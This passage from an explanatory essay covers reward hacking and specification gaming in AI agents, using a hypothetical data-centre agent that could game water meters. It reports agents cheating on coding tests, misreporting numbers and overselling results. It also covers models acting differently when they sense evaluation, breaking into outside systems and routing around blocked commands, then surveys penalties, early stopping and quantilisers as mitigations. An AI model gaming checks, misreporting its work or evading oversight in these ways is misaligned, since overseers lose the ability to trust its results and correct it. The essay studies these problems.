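| Claude Opus 4.6, early version of a METR coding test | Attempts with reward hacking | About 80% | Rogero |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max, a public coding benchmark | Successes that retrieved a known solution | 63% | Rogero |
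| Coding agents in sessions with real users | Severe cases of overselling results or evading review | Nearly 2% | Rogero |

The first two rows come from tests where a shortcut was available and useful, so they don't measure how often models cheat in general. The last row is closer to everyday use but includes only the most serious cases.

Comparisons between models don't agree either. Rogero lists two groups that found more gaming in more capable models, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third that found less. One possible explanation is that capability has two opposite effects. If models mostly game a task when they are stuck, then

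share of runs gamed = share in which the model gets stuck × share of those in which it then games the task

A better model gets stuck less often, but may be better at finding an exploit when it does. With invented numbers:

| Model and tasks | Gets stuck | Games when stuck | Runs gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, standard tasks | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Stronger model, standard tasks | 10% | 60% | 6% |
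| Stronger model, harder tasks | 50% | 60% | 30% |

As models became more capable, gaming would fall on a benchmark of standard tasks but rise on one whose tasks got harder as the models improved. Thaman's results fit this pattern, since some models that didn't game the standard tasks gamed harder versions. So does the finding by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues that agents took forbidden shortcuts far more often once the official procedure was blocked. The formula leaves out models that game tasks they could have done properly, and such gaming may account for some of the 63% above.

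The change in form is much clearer. The boat drove in circles, while recent models have searched the web for answer keys, extracted hidden tests and attacked other companies. This is partly because recent models have more opportunities, such as internet access, which the boat lacked. But blocking one route often leads an agent to try another. When the team behind the Qwen models blocked certain commands for reaching the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried other commands.

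Gaming on this scale also makes the tests less reliable. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is roughly the length of the longest tasks it is likely to complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. METR's estimate for the model ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating, and it considered none of these values reliable.

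Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, at first looked like a breakthrough. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) reports that the model cheated in about 10% of runs on a new benchmark, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2's rate was close to zero in most of the benchmark's environments.

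Then peralice added a line to one of the remaining environments, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. On a separate coding task, Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of its work outside the metered function, as Mythos Preview had done. In peralice's view, Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and has mainly become better at recognising traps. However, peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the result for the added line comes from a single environment.

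Anthropic's own tests give some reason to think that models act differently when they believe they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the company's figures for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge found that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, so nobody can correct the measured rates for this effect.

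After Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises, Anthropic recreated one of the situations and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The company is cautious about this improvement because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. It also expects reward hacking in training to become harder to reduce as models advance.

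The behaviour is hard to catch, even for people who are looking for it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark on which OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents both explicitly gamed programming tasks. The paper found that an AI judge was very good at spotting clear cases and that extra hidden tests added little. But peralice nearly overruled a judge that had correctly flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs, because the model's explanations were so convincing that the flags looked like errors. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

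### From test scores to water meters

No developer appears to have published results from an AI that it rewarded for avoiding resources that people use, so the data centre's designer can't use these cases to estimate how often an agent would game the meters. But the cases make it unwise to assume that it wouldn't, particularly if the agent can influence what the meters record.

Gaming may be less common at the data centre than in a coding test. An agent can rewrite a scoring program in seconds, but a sealed meter that belongs to the water company is much harder to alter, and connecting a borehole takes a pump and probably a contractor. The agent also gets only one reward a day, so it would learn slowly from trial and error on site. But it would have months to look for loopholes, and a developer would probably train it first in a simulator, where it could simulate millions of days and exploit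 any mistake in the simulated meters.

A penalty can work under the right conditions, as it did for the animals in *HarvestBench*. The game itself counted the animals, and the models had no practical way to change the count or find an animal it would miss. A designer can protect a count of water use from tampering by having the town read the meters. Making sure the meters catch all the water is much harder, because water can reach the site by routes nobody has thought of.

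A direct test would need fairly few resources. Researchers could put agents in charge of a simulated data centre with an unmetered borehole and record both metered and actual water use at different values of β. The runs at β = 0 would show whether agents use the borehole to escape the penalty or would use it anyway.

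## Limiting how hard an AI pursues a proxy

Most of the exploits that trained AI systems have found are things people rarely do. Few CoastRunners players would circle a lagoon in a burning boat, and few data-centre managers would sink a borehole to get around a water meter. So a proxy that works well for ordinary behaviour may stay useful if the designer stops the AI's search before it leaves that range. Maier and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI needs such a limit because nobody can find in advance the point at which a proxy fails. This also makes it hard to know where to set the limit. Researchers have proposed several ways to limit the search, which differ mainly in what the designer has to know.

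### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

An agent could then move from π to π′, raise its score and make things worse. The data centre's reward is hackable because it ranks the borehole plan above the reduced-load plan, even though the reduced-load plan is better for the town.

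In one of their examples, a robot cleans a house with three rooms that matter equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Roughly, a designer can leave things out as long as together they don't matter more than any single thing on the list. A list of only mains water and electricity would probably fail this test in a town that also needs groundwater, clean air and farmland.

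This robot either cleans a room or doesn't. An agent that can also choose at random is much harder to reward safely. Suppose the data centre has three cooling plans, and the proxy ranks them correctly:

| Plan | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 50 |
| C | 100 | 100 |
| C on 60% of days, A on the rest | 60 | 60 |

The mixed plan is better for the town than B, but the proxy ranks it lower. Skalse and colleagues prove that a disagreement like this always occurs when the agent can vary its probabilities freely, unless the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. This holds even among only the policies that score close to the proxy's maximum. But if the agent has a finite set of policies, some imperfect proxy is always unhackable, which is a reason to let the agent choose only from plans that somebody has approved.

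The definition is very strict, as they acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if hacking is merely possible, even when it involves pairs of policies that training would never reach. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters if its reward ranks that outcome below clean plates.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how designers choose proxies. A designer imagines some typical behaviour, the *base policy*, and picks a measure that goes with the true objective there. Their definition therefore requires the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Such a proxy is hackable if maximising it leaves people worse off than the base policy did:

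J_true(best policy for the proxy) < J_true(base policy)

The data centre fits this well. Under its human managers, the town had enough water when readings were low, but an agent that maximises R leaves it with less water than the managers did. The definition is more useful because it doesn't rule out a proxy merely for ranking two excellent plans in the wrong order. But the managers are the standard, so if they were already draining the aquifer, an agent that drained it slightly more slowly would not count as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy and proves that the corrected rewards are not hackable in this sense. This guarantee is similarly limited, since it only rules out doing worse than the reference policy.

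### How the true reward rises and falls

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The researchers needed a true reward that they could check easily, so they used one large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments to serve as proxies, then optimised against these proxies and measured how the large model's score changed.

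One of their methods was *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes most. They measured the distance from the original model by the *KL divergence*, which is zero if the new policy behaves exactly like the old one and grows as it favours things the old one rarely did. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed

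best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the best-of-n score would peak at 147 answers. Choosing from a million would keep only 38% of the peak gain, and choosing from 24 million would lose all of it.

The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula to data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak true score. A larger policy did not overoptimise noticeably more than a smaller one, which surprised the researchers. Penalising the KL divergence had the same effect as stopping sooner and did not improve the true score at a given KL distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

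*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn directly from people's preferences, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula still fitted. Correcting for the models' habit of writing longer answers didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

None of this told a designer how far to go with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a rule. If the proxy has learned from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of K from where it started, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

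√(min(log M, K))

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If K is much below log M, the designer wastes data, and if it is much above, the agent optimizes for the proxy's errors. Aouad and his coauthors proved upper and lower bounds that match up to constants in a simple model where the answers' true values are independent and normally distributed. They then tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons from a large reward model, and it explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

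Suppose the townspeople compared pairs of days and reported which had left them better off. Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by only about 41%. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1, the number of plans the agent searches should grow only about as fast as the number of comparisons. A thousand comparisons would be a poor basis for searching a million plans. Even a perfect balance between search and comparisons would not protect the aquifer if it were falling too slowly for the townspeople to notice, because their verdicts would also be wrong.

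### Penalising departures from ordinary behaviour

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually penalize KL divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, because a policy can get a huge proxy reward while hardly differing from the original model.

Suppose that under the human managers, a meter error exceeded x with probability 1/x³. The agent copies the managers nearly every day, but on a few days it causes an enormous error in its own favour. In each row below, these errors raise the agent's average metered saving by 15 and give the town nothing. The last column shows the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, another measure of how much two policies differ.

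| Size of the error | How often the agent causes it | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 1 day in 100 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| Over 100,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | 0.002 | 10 million |
| Over 10 million | 1 day in a million | 0.00003 | 1 billion |

The more extreme an error is, the less often the agent needs to exploit it, and the smaller the KL penalty. This exploit may be rare in practice. Kwa's team searched for strings of text with extreme scores, but using them would have greatly increased the KL divergence for almost no extra reward. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the KL penalty allows the true value to grow without limit.

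Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the χ² divergence instead. It averages, over everything the new policy does, how many times more often it does that thing than the base policy, and then subtracts 1. They prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8. If the managers used some plan on half of all days and the agent uses it every day, χ² is 1. Should this raise the proxy by one standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least half of one. If the managers used the plan on one day in a thousand, χ² is 999, and the proxy would have to rise by 19 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement. If they never used it, χ² is infinite, so a penalised agent would leave the plan alone. The guarantee needs the rewards to have a finite variance, however. If the chance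 of an error above x fell more slowly than 1/x², the χ² column in the table would shrink too.

The usual penalty compares the actions two policies would take in the same situation. They instead compare *occupancy*, which is how often each policy ends up in each situation and what it does there. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. Similarly, an agent that opened the borehole valve a little wider than the managers used to could look normal every day while the aquifer emptied over a year.

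The researchers tested these penalties in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true objective was short journeys. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked the slip roads, which kept motorway traffic fast but left cars on the slip roads waiting indefinitely. In the other four environments, the proxy ignored the political damage from pandemic lockdowns, put the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health, scored a chatbot with a small reward model instead of a large one, or rewarded a robot for standing in a sprinkler where all the tomatoes looked watered. The table gives the true reward (higher is better).

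| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72,600 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57,380 | −29.57 | −599,000 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1,330 | −12.20 | −73,400 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1,150 | −11.17 | −47,600 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −930 | −2.65 | −43,400 | Not tested | 8.54 |

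(For the chatbot, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy.) In every case that had been a disaster, the χ² penalty on occupancy led to a better result than the base policy. It captured 86% of the possible improvement for the diabetes patient but only 11% in the pandemic, where the best policy was presumably very different from the base policy. These results use the best penalty weight, which the researchers found by looking at the true reward. A real designer can't do that, although the χ² penalties did well over a fairly wide range of weights.

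At the data centre, this method would probably keep the agent away from a borehole that no manager had used, but it would give much less protection if managers had used the borehole now and then. It also depends on how the designer describes a situation. The occupancy reflects the slow drain only if the description includes the water table, and a designer who forgot to list groundwater as a resource may well forget it here too. Finally, the method doesn't limit the number of sites. Even if one site's ordinary draw is harmless, five hundred agents copying it could empty a river.

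### Stopping early

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the rise and fall of true reward geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies fill a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction, and a policy's total reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

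Training on a proxy is then like walking through the solid in the proxy's direction. Both rewards rise as long as the true reward's direction is less than 90° away. When the walker reaches a face, they have to slide along it, still gaining proxy reward but no longer moving directly in the proxy's direction. The walker turns again at each new face, and one of these turns may start to reduce the true reward.

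Suppose the proxy points north, and the designer knows only that the true objective lies within θ = 40° of north. If a face turns the agent 30° to the west, it is heading at most 70° away from the true objective, so it is still making progress. If a face turns it 60° to the west, it could be heading 100° away and doing harm. Karwowski and his coauthors therefore have the agent stop when

gain in proxy per unit of distance < sin θ

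where the proxy is scaled to gain 1 per unit when the agent heads straight for it. In the example, sin 40° is 0.64. The agent gains 0.87 per unit after the 30° turn and carries on, but only 0.5 after the 60° turn, so it stops.

The rule is safe because it assumes the worst. If the true objective was 40° to the *west* of north, the agent was only 20° off course after the 60° turn and gave up an excellent route. The researchers tested the rule in thousands of small simulated worlds with randomly generated rewards. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. With it, this never happened, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the kind of world. They recommend the method for cases where avoiding a decline is essential. The 19.3% figure is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail, because real proxies aren't randomly generated.

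The designer has to know θ. If the guess is too small, the result can be as bad as having no rule. At the data centre, θ has to cover everything people need, including resources that nobody has listed. A designer who estimated it by comparing the meters with better meters would miss groundwater and let the agent pursue the proxy too far. Asking experts to judge the overall effects of a sample of policies, as Karwowski and colleagues suggest, would be better, since a hydrologist might see that a policy was bad for the town even if nobody had thought to put the aquifer in the reward. They also suggest using the rule to decide when to gather more information about the true objective. A designer who revises the proxy periodically could use it to decide when the next revision is due.

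### Choosing at random from the better ordinary plans

A *quantiliser* limits the search without measuring distances or angles. Jessica Taylor proposed it while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The designer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, perhaps weighted by how likely a person is to take them. The agent ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top 10%, say, and picks one of those at random.

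This makes every action at most ten times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most ten times the ordinary level. Suppose the data centre's managers used 1,000 plans equally often. One plan ruins the aquifer, which does 1,000 units of harm that R leaves out, and that plan happens to have the highest R. The average values of R are invented.

| The agent picks from | Chance of ruin | Expected harm | Average R | Average R minus harm |
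|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 plans | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 60 | 59 |
| The top 10% | 1 in 100 | 10 | 85 | 75 |
| The top 1% | 1 in 10 | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| The single best plan | Certain | 1,000 | 100 | −900 |

This approach is attractive because nobody has to know which plan is harmful, or even what kind of harm to expect. A plan such as seizing the town's waterworks would be so rare among ordinary plans that making it ten times as likely would matter little. But without knowing how much harm the managers' plans do on average, the designer can't fill in this table, and so can't be sure that 10% is a better choice than 1%.

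*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. If there is a limit to how far the proxy can *understate* a plan's value, no strategy has a better guarantee than a quantiliser with a suitable cut-off. If there is a limit only to how far the proxy can *overstate* a plan's value, the best guarantee comes from either maximising the proxy or imitating the ordinary behaviour. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. Understatement can cause a quantiliser to choose harmful plans. Suppose that on half of all days the managers did 20 units of good that R doesn't count, such as sharing spare water with the farmers, and on the other half they did 20 units of uncounted harm, so that the two cancel out on average. The plans with the highest R may all come from the harmful half, in which case a quantiliser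 would repeat the harm without the good that had offset it.

Carey also tested quantilisers that learned from recordings of people playing three games. They beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score in all three, because the ordinary agents gamed the proxy. Only the strictest quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation, and only in a game about making a one-legged robot hop. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including a pinball game that was the only one of the three where the theory gave a guarantee.

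MIRI notes that quantilisers also behave poorly when they repeat the same kind of choice. Suppose the aquifer recovers from a day of pumping, but three days in a row ruin it. The managers pumped on one day in ten, at random, so the chance of their pumping on any three given days was 1 in 1,000. If the pumping plans make up the top 10% by R, an agent that chooses afresh each morning will pump every day and is certain to ruin the aquifer, which raises the chance of ruin a thousandfold rather than tenfold. Choosing from the top 10% of three-day plans would restore the guarantee, but real damage can take years to build up, and no company has records of enough plans that long to choose from.

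### Wants that a limited amount can satisfy

All these methods restrain an agent that would still score higher with more resources. A different approach is to give the agent *satiable preferences*, which a limited amount of something fully satisfies. In the passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, Smith argues that an AI able to rewrite its own goals could put itself at a "bliss point", where its preferences are fully satisfied and it has no use for infinite water, energy or land. He proposes giving fairly capable AIs this ability, so that one could turn itself into "a harmless stoner". He adds that people show a similar tendency, since their consumption shifts from goods to services as they get richer.

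It is unclear why an agent would make the change. The data-centre agent judges every plan by R, and a plan to stop caring about R would probably lead to a low R. An agent that cared only about the number in its reward register might set it to the maximum, but it would then have a reason to guard the register. The company would also have little use for an agent in a state of bliss. In the essay on sunlight that MIRI published, Yudkowsky writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another.

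A more practical version is a *satisficer*, an agent that stops once a plan is good enough. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives the example of an agent that wants an expected nine paperclips and is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten. An agent that wanted to be as sure as possible of having ten would go on counting them obsessively. Similarly, the data-centre agent always has a use for one more reserve tank if it maximises its chance of finishing its required 90 units of work, but it can stop at the second tank if a 99% chance is good enough.

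Yudkowsky objects that satisficing is unstable, because building a maximiser is also a way to reach a good-enough result and might take the least effort. The data-centre agent could hand its job to an agent that pursues it harder, and the result would still count as good enough. This shows that a satisficer may build a maximiser, not that it will, because a satisficer has no reason to prefer that plan to any other that is good enough. But it also has no reason to prefer a safe plan to a disastrous one if both are good enough, so satisficing still leaves a safety concern.

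Quantilisers handle this problem better, because if handing over to a maximiser is very rare among ordinary actions, a quantiliser will rarely do it, however well that action would score. MIRI made this point in 2015, when almost no manager would have thought of delegating to an AI. Now that companies routinely give whole jobs to AI agents, delegation may be among the most common actions in the records, and the designer would have to remove it from the list of plans by hand. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes a research programme on other ways to build agents that don't maximise an objective.

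Yudkowsky also objects that an easygoing AI can't solve hard problems and so isn't the most profitable kind, which means companies will keep training until they get one that perseveres. He cites a security test in which OpenAI's o1 was supposed to break into a program, but the program failed to start. The model found a different weakness in the test system, started the program itself and made it print the answer. Yudkowsky thinks that such persistence comes with general problem-solving ability, and that there is no equally simple version of o1 that solves hard problems but gives up when the program fails to start.

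Some agents took forbidden shortcuts when the official procedure failed, which supports the part of the argument about persistence. However, o1 was pursuing a goal with a definite end, and working hard to finish a job is different from always seeking more. A company could profit from an agent that would try anything sensible to complete today's 90 units and then stop, but a rival's agent would go on to complete 100. Yudkowsky thinks the way out is an international treaty to shut down the development of superintelligence. For something as ordinary as a town's water, a condition in every data centre's operating licence might be enough.

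Developers could also accept that training will leave an AI with some unintended wants, and meet the ones that take few resources to satisfy. For example, an AI that has come to care about its score could receive a high score for every task unless someone catches it undermining the people in charge. It could also receive a small bonus for good work. If the data-centre agent wants reward, it would get a high score by default but nothing if an inspector finds it using the borehole.

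| Payment scheme | Reduced load | Borehole, undetected | Borehole pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 70 | 90 | 22% |
| 90 plus a tenth of R | 97 | 99 | 2% |

The guaranteed reward makes cheating much less worthwhile for the agent, and the company gives up almost nothing by providing it, because the reward is only a number. An agent that also wanted to be helpful might focus more on the work itself. But it might equally become lazy, since good work earns it very little extra. The agent also has to trust the company to keep providing the reward.

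The scheme's most serious weakness is that an AI may have a want that cheap payments can't satisfy. Yudkowsky expects training to produce a jumble of wants, and one that can never be fully satisfied is enough to make an AI seek more energy for ever. Satisfying the others could make such an agent more dangerous, because it would have nothing else to pursue. The scheme also relies on inspectors having at least a 2% chance of finding the borehole, and on the agent using the borehole to get reward. If the agent pumps out of habit from training, a guaranteed payment gives it no reason to stop unless it recognises that it could lose the payment by pumping.
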